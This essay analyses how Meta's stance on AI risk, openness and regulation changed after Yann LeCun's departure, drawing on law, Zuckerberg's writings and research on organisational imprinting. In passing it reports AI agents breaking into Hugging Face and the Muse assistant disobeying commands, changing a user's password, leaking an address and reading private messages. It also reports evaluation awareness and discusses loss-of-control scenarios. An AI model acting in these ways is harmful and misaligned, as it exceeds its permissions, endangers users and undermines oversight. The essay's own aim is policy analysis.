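California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months before version 2. Large developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, review it every year and justify any material change. They must also publish reports on new models, give California summaries of the risks from using models internally, and protect whistleblowers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, a risk that Meta's first framework had not covered.

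Version 2 matches these requirements so closely that Meta's lawyers very likely consulted SB 53. Meta adopted the same number of operations as one of its triggers, added a log that explains changes, and promised reports on internal use to "relevant authorities". Its new whistleblower protocol covers a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", the same phrase the law uses.

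California's SB 53 may also help explain why Meta no longer promises to stop development. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2025 that nothing in the United States obliged Meta to keep its promises. SB 53 lets California fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make fewer absolute promises. The fine is trivial for Meta, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules would do more harm.

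The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. Meta refused to sign the code, but its rule for reassessing its own framework closely follows the code's wording. Meta will reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or Meta's compliance with it, has been materially undermined. New York's RAISE Act can only have influenced the framework indirectly, since it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

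The laws leave the choice of tests and thresholds largely to the company, and the influence of new people is easier to see in those choices. Yue was the contact for the first Muse report, and Nathaniel Li, the lead author of the weapons test that Scale AI helped to create, was the contact for the second. Meta used that test on both models, along with MASK, another project of Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety. Meta also published two findings that SB 53 did not require it to disclose: its model behaved harmfully in nearly half the cases of one test, and Apollo had found a record level of evaluation awareness. People who had spent years building such tests would naturally want to run them and report the results.

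This evidence is circumstantial, because Meta's rivals had already been testing for dangerous autonomy, and any company selling agents to outside developers would have had to catch up. Even if LeCun's colleagues had still been in charge in 2026, the law would probably have forced Meta to cover loss of control and publish reports. They might well have chosen fewer tests for it and described the danger more skeptically.

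Under pressure from Washington, Meta made its next commitment on 29 September 2026, when it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with full access could check Wang's decisions in a way nobody outside Meta can under the current framework. But NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters reported that in August his administration told developers its planned voluntary safety tests would exempt open-weight models, even though a company cannot recall such models if an auditor later finds a fault.

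## Which of LeCun's positions does Meta still hold?

Meta still agrees with LeCun that concentrated power is the main danger from AI, that governments should not slow its development, and that talk of doom does harm. It has dropped his view that language models are a dead end, and Zuckerberg now expects superintelligence within a few years. Zuckerberg has been inconsistent about whether people could lose control of superintelligence. Meta still publishes the weights of some models but keeps its strongest ones closed.

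Zuckerberg set out his position in three texts. The first, his July 2025 letter "Personal Superintelligence", was 616 words long, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. The second, his essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, is about ten times as long and covers far more. In the third, a post on X on 15 September, he rejected a coordinated slowdown. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) described this as an apparent break with the leaders of rival companies.

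| Question | LeCun | Zuckerberg and Meta in 2026 | Does Meta still agree with LeCun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence near? | Not with present methods | Yes, within a few years | No |
| Can LLMs lead to it? | No, it needs world models | Meta is scaling up LLMs to reach it | No |
| Can people lose control of it? | Only through gross incompetence | Yes, in the August essay; in October, ordinary safeguards should be enough | Partly |
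| Is concentrated power the main danger? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should weights be open? | Yes, though perhaps not for every model | For some models, but not the strongest | Partly |
| Should governments regulate? | Not research and development | Not in ways that delay American models | Mostly |
| Is talk of doom harmful? | Yes, it helps large firms capture regulation | Yes, it helps justify concentrated power | Yes, though Wang now issues warnings himself |

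### How soon, and by what route

In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. LeCun has said that a different kind of AI might reach human level within five to ten years, so their timelines are not very far apart. They disagree much more about whether the present approach will produce such systems.

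Meta launched its strongest models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* reports that Meta called them a major leap toward "personal superintelligence" and credited its work on pretraining (learning from huge amounts of data) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In an interview with Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled agreeing to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models. He probably would not have agreed to this if he had believed LeCun, his former chief scientist.

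The bet has worked so far. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent benchmark that combines several tests, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. It came first on the Personal Superintelligence Index, but Meta developed that test, as Wang acknowledged in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*.

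These results don't settle the argument with LeCun, because the tests mostly measure work done on a computer rather than understanding of the physical world. Zuckerberg has partly conceded the point about common sense. In an October interview with the Financial Times, summarised in Khaberni's *زوكربيرغ لا يخشى خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة.. لماذا؟*, he said models do very well in particular academic fields but lack the common sense of an ideal personal assistant. Wang is more confident, writing on 22 November that the remaining gaps were "no longer intelligence" but specialised know-how, plumbing and experimentation, according to TheWrap.

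Meta also uses "superintelligence" loosely. The product it sells as superintelligence is Muse, a personal assistant that shops and fills in forms. LeCun would have little reason to object if Zuckerberg were forecasting only a very good assistant. But Zuckerberg also writes about machines that exceed human ability and redesign themselves, which raise the question of whether people could control them.

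### Can people lose control of it?

Zuckerberg departed furthest from LeCun on safety in the August essay. He wrote that AI might become so powerful that at worst it "puts humanity in peril", and he discussed existential risk, a threat LeCun had called preposterous, under its own heading.

Zuckerberg is mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement. He thinks a lab that refuses to give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself will fall behind. Yet a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He considers whether several such systems might keep one another in check, but sees no reason to count on them to be benevolent. He argues that people must direct the "significant majority" of all intelligence towards their own goals, leaving a smaller share for self-improvement.

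This answer does not fit his own figure. Suppose self-improving AI runs on a fraction *x* of the world's computing power and gets *k* times as much intelligence from it as everyone else does. Its share of the total is then

*kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*)

If *k* is 100, self-improving AI has half the world's effective intelligence once it runs on about 1% of the computing power, and 96% once it runs on 20%. People could therefore control most of the hardware and still have very little power.

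Zuckerberg thinks companies copy innovations within months, so he could reply that labs would quickly apply any efficiency gain to the computers that serve the public, which would bring *k* back towards 1. But he also calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and a lab with a hundredfold advantage would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

He also wants labs to monitor what a self-improving AI is trying to do and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if it shows any sign of harmful behaviour. He doesn't explain what would count as a sign. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but he mentions Hugging Face only as an example of defenders using open models to repair weaknesses. He doesn't mention the breach by Meta's own model, which Meta had disclosed five days before the essay appeared.

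According to Khaberni's summary, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times in October that he thinks of AI as a technology people can engineer with ordinary safeguards, and rejected the comparison with a conscious being that acts as it likes. This is very close to LeCun's argument about jet engines, but it is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, which described a dilemma about self-improvement that would not arise if ordinary safeguards were enough.

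Wang has taken the opposite view. In November he said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He repeated Zuckerberg's call to devote most computing power to serving people, so he wasn't openly disagreeing with Zuckerberg. But he asked the whole industry to depart from its "default path", and he did not suggest that ordinary engineering would be enough.

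### The argument from balance of power

Zuckerberg's main argument for Meta's policy no longer depends on AI being weak or far off. He developed it in public over the summer of 2026. The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026) counted an open letter, a newspaper article and a New York Times interview in a single week of July. Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, quoted him as calling it "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once. The August essay contains the full argument:

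1. People have conflicting interests and values, so no single system can serve all of them.
2. A single superintelligence would therefore favour some people over others, and nobody would be strong enough to check it.
3. If everyone has a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals, people and institutions will check one another, as they do in a market or a democracy.
4. People will not adopt agents they can't trust, so companies that want billions of users will have to make them trustworthy.

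He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to secure every system.

LeCun made parts of this case in 2023, and Zuckerberg also did in his 2024 letter on open source. In the new essay, Zuckerberg extends the argument to AI itself. He wants other AI systems to keep AI in check.

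The argument works best against a plan to build one trustworthy system and put its makers in charge. Even if engineers learned to control superintelligence perfectly, the people who decided what it was for would have more power than any government has ever had. Secrecy adds to the danger, because outsiders can't find faults in a model they have never seen. Zuckerberg thinks the worst course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and the attack on Hugging Face did come from an internal test. If one company's AI went wrong, it would help if other organisations had systems strong enough to respond. Unlike LeCun's case, this argument allows that some safeguards may fail.

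Zuckerberg's argument is weak because it assumes that rival agents will produce a stable balance. Two good lawyers make a trial fairer because a judge decides the case and both sides have to obey. Zuckerberg offers no such judge for competing agents. The nearest equivalent in his essay is the government, which he wants to have more computing power and sometimes better models than anyone else. That may be sensible, but it relies on concentrated power to make wide distribution safe.

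The agents may also be less independent than their owners. If each of a million agents has a 1% chance of a serious fault, and the faults are independent, about 10,000 will go wrong and 990,000 will be left to deal with them. If they all run on the same model and share its faults, there is a 1% chance that all million go wrong together. Zuckerberg accepts that several labs with different models would make the balance stronger. However, according to UNN's *Zuckerberg wants to create a giant online network of AI agents*, he said on Meta's October earnings call that he wanted "billions of Muses" working together in one network as quickly as possible. LeCun warned in 2023 about that kind of dependence on a few companies.

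Popularity is weak evidence that a personal agent is aligned with its users' interests. Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, companies will by then have solved this kind of alignment. But people often adopt products that act against their interests, because they haven't noticed or because the product is useful anyway. The Indian Express reports that Muse has given a stranger a user's home address and read private messages without permission. Muse was still near the top of the App Store. Popularity is even weaker evidence about an agent that behaves well until it can gain something by behaving badly.

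A balance among agents would not necessarily leave people in charge either. Anyone who needs a superintelligent agent to keep up with opponents in court or competitors in business will do worse by overruling it, so they will tend to let it decide. Tegmark described this kind of gradual loss of control in 2023. Wang's warning in November against a "handover" of society to AI suggests that he takes the risk seriously.

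### Biological attacks and cyberattacks

Platformer raised the more immediate objection that Zuckerberg never explains in the essay how his approach would deal with harm that people can't correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the objection is a good one.

Zuckerberg asks for "humility" about biological and chemical attacks because there are few precedents. He writes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than hacking. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, but he puts more emphasis on government, which he thinks should restrict the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials and speed up the testing and approval of treatments. He would change the strategy if harmful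 cases began to appear.

Controls on materials are a good idea whatever one thinks of AI, since a weapon needs ingredients as well as instructions. Waiting for cases is the weak part of the position, because the record Zuckerberg cites comes from a time when making such a weapon took rare expertise, which a capable model might supply. An early case could also be a pandemic. In practice Meta has been more careful and added biological safeguards to Muse Spark without waiting for an attack.

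His case is better on cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a weakness can repair it before anyone uses it. He proposes that AI companies help the government secure critical systems and give it early versions of new models, called intermediate checkpoints, during training so that officials can start fixing weaknesses before the public gets the model. But the benefit depends on people installing the repairs. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports Anthropic's suggestion that AI models could begin to copy themselves "within months", most likely on devices such as smart ovens and televisions. People seldom update such devices, so better defensive software may never reach them.

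### What remains of openness

In his July 2025 letter, quoted earlier, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was released in April 2026 and was its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Fortune (2026) noted that it was at first even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because outside developers could use it only through a private preview. Meta hoped to open later versions. Three months later, it still planned an open model based on Spark but had not released one, according to Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026).

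In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some open source models soon", and Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights the same day, as Hindustan Times reported that month in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Two months later, Meta kept the more powerful Muse Wonder closed. Meta, which used to publish its best models, therefore now publishes weaker ones.

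Safety may have been one reason for this, since Muse Spark's biological rating before safeguards would make an open release hard to justify under Meta's own framework. But Meta also had a commercial reason. Forlini reports that the more capable versions of the Muse assistant cost $20 or $100 a month, and that Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending in 2026. Meta has not said how much each reason mattered.

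The change weakens Zuckerberg's argument about power, because wide access to a closed service can spread the benefits of AI while leaving most of the power with the company that runs it. People who downloaded Llama could use it without Meta's permission, but a Muse subscriber depends on Meta, which decides what the system will do, what it costs and whether the service continues. The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would protect users' information but not give them control of the model.

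### Law, politics and the pace of development

LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. Meta's conduct is still broadly in line with that. On 18 July 2025, five months before LeCun left, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act itself. Signing was voluntary, and Meta still had to obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Kaplan objected on legal grounds rather than on the likelihood of catastrophe, so someone who thought superintelligence was close could raise the same objections.

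Platformer reports that Meta has also created four political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, to fight US state AI laws, and that it planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Part of that money is for candidates who will allow new data centres, so the spending isn't all a response to safety rules.

Zuckerberg supports some government action, including export controls on advanced chips to slow foreign labs and close cooperation between American labs and the government. But he objects to delaying American releases, writing that slowing them "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He concedes that taking longer may be safer when that lead is more than a few months, so his case for speed depends on how close China is. Platformer's account of the essay leaves out this concession.

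In September Amodei made a more ambitious proposal, that AI companies give outside evaluators extensive access and that the industry, and then countries, coordinate the pace of development. Altman and Musk, who also lead rival companies, quickly supported him. Zuckerberg answered on 15 September that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026) reports his argument that users will reject agents that don't follow their instructions, that companies face legal liability for harm, and that any lab can hire independent evaluators without an agreement, as Meta already does in some areas.

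These incentives are strongest when the harm falls on a customer who can leave or sue, and much weaker for a disaster that affects everyone, because the damage could exceed anything a company could pay. Zuckerberg also appeals to liability, but in 2024 Meta opposed California's SB 1047 partly because the bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm.

His main example was Muse. He wrote that Meta had delayed the assistant "for several months to focus on safety and security" without first asking anyone else to do the same. The Indian Express confirms the delay. A Meta vice president said the company had a version it could have released by about April and spent months improving its safety. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to fraudulent websites.

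But the same report's account of how the delay ended is unflattering. In August an agent made by Instinct, a 14-person start-up, was becoming popular. Three unnamed people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg told Wang and Friedman that Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Two of the three said Wang and Friedman knew of recent problems, including a case in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct led to the launch and pointed to the months of delay.

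If the unnamed sources are right, Muse is a good example of why people want coordination, because Meta was willing to wait only until it thought waiting would lose it the market. Even if they are wrong, delaying a consumer app is very different from pacing frontier research. Meta could keep training stronger models during the delay, and it launched Muse Wonder five weeks later.

Meta's refusal may matter more now that its models are competitive. Forlini describes a slowdown as a "weakest link" problem, in which one company that keeps going forces the others to speed up again. If six labs each independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, all six would keep it only about 53% of the time. A company far behind the leaders could ignore the agreement without much damage, because the others could slow down for a while and still be ahead, but by October Meta was no longer that far behind.

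Zuckerberg has accepted some limits on his own authority. In the August essay, he announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This goes further than LeCun's general assurances about responsible engineers, although Zuckerberg still controls enough votes to replace the directors. Meta also signed the voluntary White House accord in September, and Khaberni, citing the Financial Times, reports that Zuckerberg played a prominent part in it. When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it claimed its strongest safeguards yet against biological and cyber misuse, according to Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). But *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau* (2026) notes that Meta released the model before publishing the full report, which was to include further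 safety evaluations.

### The complaint about doom

Zuckerberg still dislikes the way other AI companies talk about danger, but his reason has changed. In 2017 he complained that doomsday scenarios could hold back useful technology. In the August essay, his main objection is that fear leads people to accept an "extreme concentration of power" as the only safe course. LeCun made a similar charge against named executives in 2023.

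Zuckerberg also writes that he can't understand why anyone who expects AI to make much of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. That is a reasonable question to ask Amodei and Altman. The usual answer is that others will build it anyway, so more careful people should get there first. Zuckerberg accepts much the same reasoning when he argues that a lab must allow some recursive self-improvement or fall behind.

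Meta's own chief AI officer, Wang, now makes it harder for the company to dismiss such warnings. He wrote in November that the next year would matter greatly for humanity's future. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) quotes him criticising "lazy thinking" in the industry, including the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left to solve. Like Zuckerberg, he remains optimistic that people can build a good future with AI, but he thinks the industry will have to change course to do so.

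### Did Meta keep the conclusions and drop the premise?

On regulation, Meta has roughly kept LeCun's policy while dropping his premise that dangerous AI is far off. Zuckerberg now thinks superintelligence is close and could endanger humanity, yet he resists domestic delays about as firmly as the company did when LeCun was its chief AI scientist. He can hold both positions because he argues from the balance of power that the approach of superintelligence is a reason to distribute it faster.

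The hypothesis fits Meta's position on openness less well. Meta changed its policy on open weights as its models became more capable, as one would expect if the old policy had depended partly on the models being weak. Clegg had defended Llama 2 by saying it was "quite stupid", a description that doesn't fit Muse Wonder.

The hypothesis also overstates the importance of distance in LeCun's thinking. He is confident mainly because he believes engineers will keep control, a view Zuckerberg came close to endorsing in October. Meta has clearly rejected LeCun's forecast about language models, but Zuckerberg may have kept more of LeCun's confidence about control than the August essay suggests.

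Commercial interest explains the pattern at least as well. Meta kept the positions that help it build data centres and release products quickly, and dropped the ones that had become expensive. It could not keep telling investors that language models were a dead end while spending more than $100 billion on them, and publishing Muse Wonder's weights would have undercut its subscriptions. Platformer points out that many of the essay's other proposals also suit Meta, including fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. This does not make Zuckerberg insincere, since he has argued against fear of AI for more than a decade. But Meta would probably have slowed down as well as closing its models if it had acted mainly out of fear, and a belief in distributed power, had that been its main motive, would have led it to publish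 its best model's weights.

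## What does the case show about imprinting by a leader who was not the founder?

LeCun clearly shaped how FAIR worked, but it is much less clear that he had a lasting effect on how Meta as a whole viewed AI risk. Research on imprinting gives some reason to expect this difference. Scholars have best documented the influence of founders who set the terms on which people work, as LeCun did at FAIR. In the wider company, he was an adviser to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, who never left.

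### What counts as an imprint

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe brought the idea of imprinting into the study of organisations in 1965. In *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (republished online in 2010), he started from the fact that types of organisation have a history. The building trades' way of organising work, for example, needed fairly dense settlement, legally enforceable contracts and workers who could change employers. Stinchcombe thought it had survived partly because it suits construction and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

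Those two reasons need separating in Meta's case too. If a company keeps a practice because it is still useful, that is weak evidence of anyone's lasting influence, since a new owner who knew nothing of the company's history would keep it too. Better evidence of LeCun's lasting influence would be something Meta kept after the original reason for it had gone, or after it had become a nuisance.

In a 2013 review of the research, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik divided imprinting into three parts: an organisation goes through a short sensitive period in which it is unusually open to influence, takes on features of its surroundings or leaders during that period, and keeps those features after conditions change. Founding is the obvious sensitive period, but *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, a later study that builds on the review, quotes their broader definition of such periods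 as "periods of transition". A leader who arrives years after the founding can therefore imprint an organisation, and a later upheaval can replace that imprint.

Facebook was nine years old when LeCun joined, but it was only beginning to build up AI research. He may have arrived during a sensitive period for the company's AI work without being able to affect much else.

### Founders' terms of employment

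The most detailed evidence on founders comes from a Stanford University study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) uses data on 100 firms to examine how founders' ideas about employment affected the way the firms later managed their staff. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) examines what happened when firms abandoned those ideas.

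The firms had at least ten employees and were mostly no more than ten years old. Of the 173 in the study, 101 gave usable figures on staff turnover, and a typical firm had about 40 employees. Interviewers asked founders whether they had started with an "organizational model or blueprint" in mind, and asked current chief executives a parallel question. The researchers classified the answers by three elements:

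- **Attachment:** what would keep people at the firm, such as affection for it, interesting work or money.
- **Selection:** whether the firm would hire for immediate skills, long-term potential or cultural fit.
- **Control:** whether colleagues, professional standards, formal procedures or a boss would keep the work on course.

FAIR under LeCun closely resembled what Baron and colleagues call the star model, which they compare to academic science. A star firm hires elite people for their potential, keeps them with challenging work and trusts their professional standards. The model accounted for 42.3% of the firms in medical technology and research, but only 1.6% of the other firms. The conditions LeCun says he set in 2013 were all about employment. He wanted to publish, stay in New York and keep his university post. His later objection that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do was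 about control.

Founders' models lasted best while the founders stayed in charge. Where a founder was still chief executive, 64.3% of firms had changed none of the three elements, compared with 23.6% where somebody else ran the firm. Changing the model also went with higher turnover. In one of the researchers' calculations, which allows for a change of chief executive, each changed element adds 0.643 to the square root of the annual turnover rate. For a firm that would otherwise lose 10% of its staff a year, changing two elements gives

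(√10 + 2 × 0.643)² ≈ 20%

The extra departures seem to have come mainly from long-serving employees, since the firms that had changed the most had a smaller share of people who had been there five years or more.

Meta changed the control element in 2025, when it put FAIR under Alexandr Wang and began reviewing its papers more strictly. It arguably changed attachment too, by competing for researchers with enormous pay offers. LeCun's departure after 12 years fits the Stanford pattern well, as does some of the bitterness. Baron and colleagues found tentative signs that turnover is higher when a firm's first chief executive changes the model and stays than when a successor changes it. They suggest that a founder who remains is a constant reminder of how far the firm has moved from the original bargain. Zuckerberg had agreed to LeCun's terms himself, and was still in charge when Meta tightened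 them.

A founder's model can also survive a new leader. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed the Stanford firms until June 2001 and separated the effects of changing the model from those of changing the leader. Among 154 firms, changing the founder's model roughly tripled the rate of failure, while appointing an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on it. Outsiders did slow the growth of market value at firms that had gone public. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) summarised the lesson: what mattered was whether the original model survived the transition. Hannan and colleagues found that only 18 of the 60 firms that brought in an outsider kept the founder's model.

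There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. Founders were recalling what they had thought years earlier, and the researchers could not date the changes precisely. A founder whose model works is also more likely to keep the job, so the founder's presence may not be what preserves the model. Baron and colleagues call their findings on changing models "suggestive, not definitive". The firms were far smaller than Meta, and nobody asked their founders whether the products might be dangerous. The study is therefore some evidence about FAIR's working conditions, but very little about how a company forms a view of human extinction. If anything, its results for whole firms point towards Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and is still its chief executive.

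### Ernst Abbe at Zeiss

Ernst Abbe, a physicist who helped build the German optics firm Zeiss, is a useful comparison because he did not found it. *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* traces the firm from 1846, when Carl Zeiss started it, to 1990. Carl Zeiss wanted to design microscopes from scientific principles instead of trial and error, and asked Abbe to find those principles. Abbe joined in 1866, 20 years after the founding, and had worked out the theory by 1872. Science-based design became a lasting feature of the company.

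It survived even though, by the end of the Second World War, the firm had lost its patent documents, its technical drawings and many of its employees. The US Army moved 77 of the most important staff from Jena, which was about to come under Soviet control, to the American zone, where they started a West German Zeiss. They rebuilt much of the old structure for precision manufacturing and science-based design in a very different economy. This is stronger evidence of imprinting than anything at Meta, where LeCun left less than a year ago and many of the people who worked with him remain.

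The study identifies four ways in which Zeiss and Abbe passed on their methods: early decisions, teaching, personal example and formal rules. LeCun used the first three at FAIR. He chose its first researchers, directed their work and showed them by his own conduct that a Meta scientist could argue freely in public. He had less success with formal rules. He made publication a condition of taking the job, but Meta later added a review. There is no sign that the company ever wrote his dismissal of existential risk into a rule. Its first safety framework came closest by leaving out loss of control, which Meta added in 2026.

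Abbe also had much more power than LeCun. He became a co-owner in 1876, took over when Zeiss died in 1888, and in 1891 transferred the firm to a foundation he had set up. He changed how the company designed its main product, whereas FAIR was separate from most of Facebook's products. The researcher chose Zeiss because it was an extreme example of persistence, so the case shows how a leader who arrives after the founding can imprint a company, but not how often this happens.

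A study of a much younger organisation suggests that an imprint can also survive by changing. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The original imprint remained under the new leaders, but its purpose and form changed. Openness at Meta may have changed similarly. For LeCun in 2013 it meant publishing papers. By 2023 it meant releasing Llama's weights, and in 2026 Zuckerberg was using it as an argument about who should hold power. But if both the purpose and the form of an imprint can change, almost anything could count as its survival. For example, Zuckerberg's support for giving everyone a personal agent comes partly from LeCun's openness, but relying on an agent that runs on Meta's servers is close to the dependence on a few companies that LeCun warned about.

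None of these studies deals with a lab inside a large company, where the founder's influence has to spread beyond the lab. It could spread through people who move from the lab to other teams, or through company-wide rules that copy the lab's. The first was limited at Meta because most of the researchers behind the first Llama model, who were best placed to bring FAIR's habits to the product teams, left before those teams became important.

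### Do organisations collect like-minded people?

A leader can also have a lasting effect through the people who join and stay. In a 1987 address, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that "the attributes of people" fundamentally determine how organisations behave (quoted and summarised in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). People apply to places where they expect to find others like themselves (attraction). Those places hire applicants who resemble the existing staff (selection), and people who don't fit tend to leave (attrition). Over time the staff become more alike, even if nobody persuades anyone to change their views.

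LeCun's fame would have strongly influenced who applied to FAIR. Researchers who disliked secrecy had good reason to go there, while those terrified of superintelligence might have preferred DeepMind. If applicants did sort themselves this way, FAIR could have stayed skeptical long after LeCun stopped managing it in 2018, because the people he had attracted would have kept hiring people like themselves.

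The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* tested attraction by comparing people who had job offers from the same two organisations, grouped by which offer they accepted. The groups differed in their need for achievement but not in the other needs measured, which is only weak support. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined attrition, the last stage, and found no relationship between similarity of personality and leaving. Other research finds that staff grow alike, but the evidence that founders and top managers cause this is mostly indirect. These tests also concern personality, and people with similar personalities can have opposite opinions about whether AI will escape human control.

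Turnover also limits how long a leader's original recruits can preserve a culture. Quartz put FAIR at roughly 100 staff in early 2018. FAIR's own turnover is not public, but if it had matched the Stanford average of about 13% a year, the number left after eight years would be

100 × 0.87⁸ ≈ 33

At 26% a year, one standard deviation above that average, only nine would remain. Either group could still have considerable influence if its members were senior and helped choose their successors. But in 2025 Meta hired prominent outsiders and cut about 600 jobs, which would have weakened that influence.

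The cases of Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster suggest that people who took the danger of AI seriously could work at FAIR, though two people are too few to represent the lab. Schneider's model fits the months after June 2025 better. LeCun, who complained that the new recruits were all convinced by language models, left Meta.

### What should have happened once LeCun left

Five explanations of Meta's skepticism lead to different expectations about the period after LeCun left. The table compares those expectations with what had happened by November 2026, separately for the company and for FAIR.

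| Explanation | Expected after LeCun left | Meta as a company | FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun left a lasting stamp | His positions persist without him, even where they become inconvenient | **Weak.** Meta still opposes delays and warns about concentrated power, but closed its strongest models and rejects his forecast about LLMs | **Partly right.** The lab still shares some research, but two of its researchers warned of dangers he dismissed |
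| The view depended on his presence | Skepticism and openness fade once he is gone | **Partly right.** Zuckerberg now discusses existential risk, but openness was already shrinking and opposition to delays has not faded | **Doubtful.** Meta tightened its review of papers while he was still there |
| The view was Zuckerberg's own | It stays as long as he does | **Mostly right** on regulation and talk of doom, **partly right** on the danger itself | **Little evidence.** Zuckerberg can reorganise the lab, but his view does not settle what its researchers think |
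| Commercial interest | Positions move with Meta's place in the market | **Mostly right.** Meta became more closed as it began to sell access to its models, and still resists delays | **Mostly right.** Openness survives best where it costs Meta little |
| Law and new hires | Commitments change, but Zuckerberg's rhetoric does not | **Mostly right** on commitments, **partly right** on rhetoric, which changed in August 2026 and partly changed back | **Partly right.** Koyejo joined to work on security, but Weston's concern did not come from a new hire |

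Meta's continued resistance to a slowdown hardly helps us choose between explanations, since we would expect it if LeCun had a lasting influence, if Zuckerberg had always held the view, or if delays simply cost the company money. Meta's decision to close its strongest models is more informative, because a lasting commitment to openness should have made it less likely, while a wish to sell subscriptions should have made it more likely.

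Bayes' rule makes the difference easier to see. For two explanations, the odds after learning a fact are

new odds = old odds × P(fact if LeCun left a stamp) / P(fact if commerce explains it)

These probabilities are only illustrative. Suppose the chance that Meta would go on resisting delays is 80% if LeCun left a stamp and 90% if commercial interest explains its policy. Someone who began with even odds would then lower the probability that LeCun left a stamp from 50% to 47%. Suppose also that the chance that Meta would close its best models is 25% on the first explanation and 75% on the second. The closure alone would lower the same probability from 50% to 25%. The two explanations could both be partly true, so the figures show how strongly each fact favors one over the other, not how much influence LeCun had.

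The timing suggests that Meta's views did not depend on LeCun's presence. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025, five months before LeCun left, that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The stricter review of papers also began before he left. His authority may have mattered more than his presence, since he had lost much of it by then. But Meta took that authority away because it wanted better language models and faster products, so the loss may have been a result of the company's changing interests rather than an independent cause of the change in its views.

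The commercial explanation does well partly because it can account for both open and closed releases. Giving Llama away could undercut rivals that charged for their models, while keeping Muse closed could bring in subscription revenue. Muse Spark fits slightly less well, because Meta closed it while still behind its main rivals, when an open release might again have won users. The explanation therefore has to depend on what Meta hoped to sell as well as how it ranked against rivals. Meta may also have kept Muse Spark closed because the model posed a high biological risk before safeguards.

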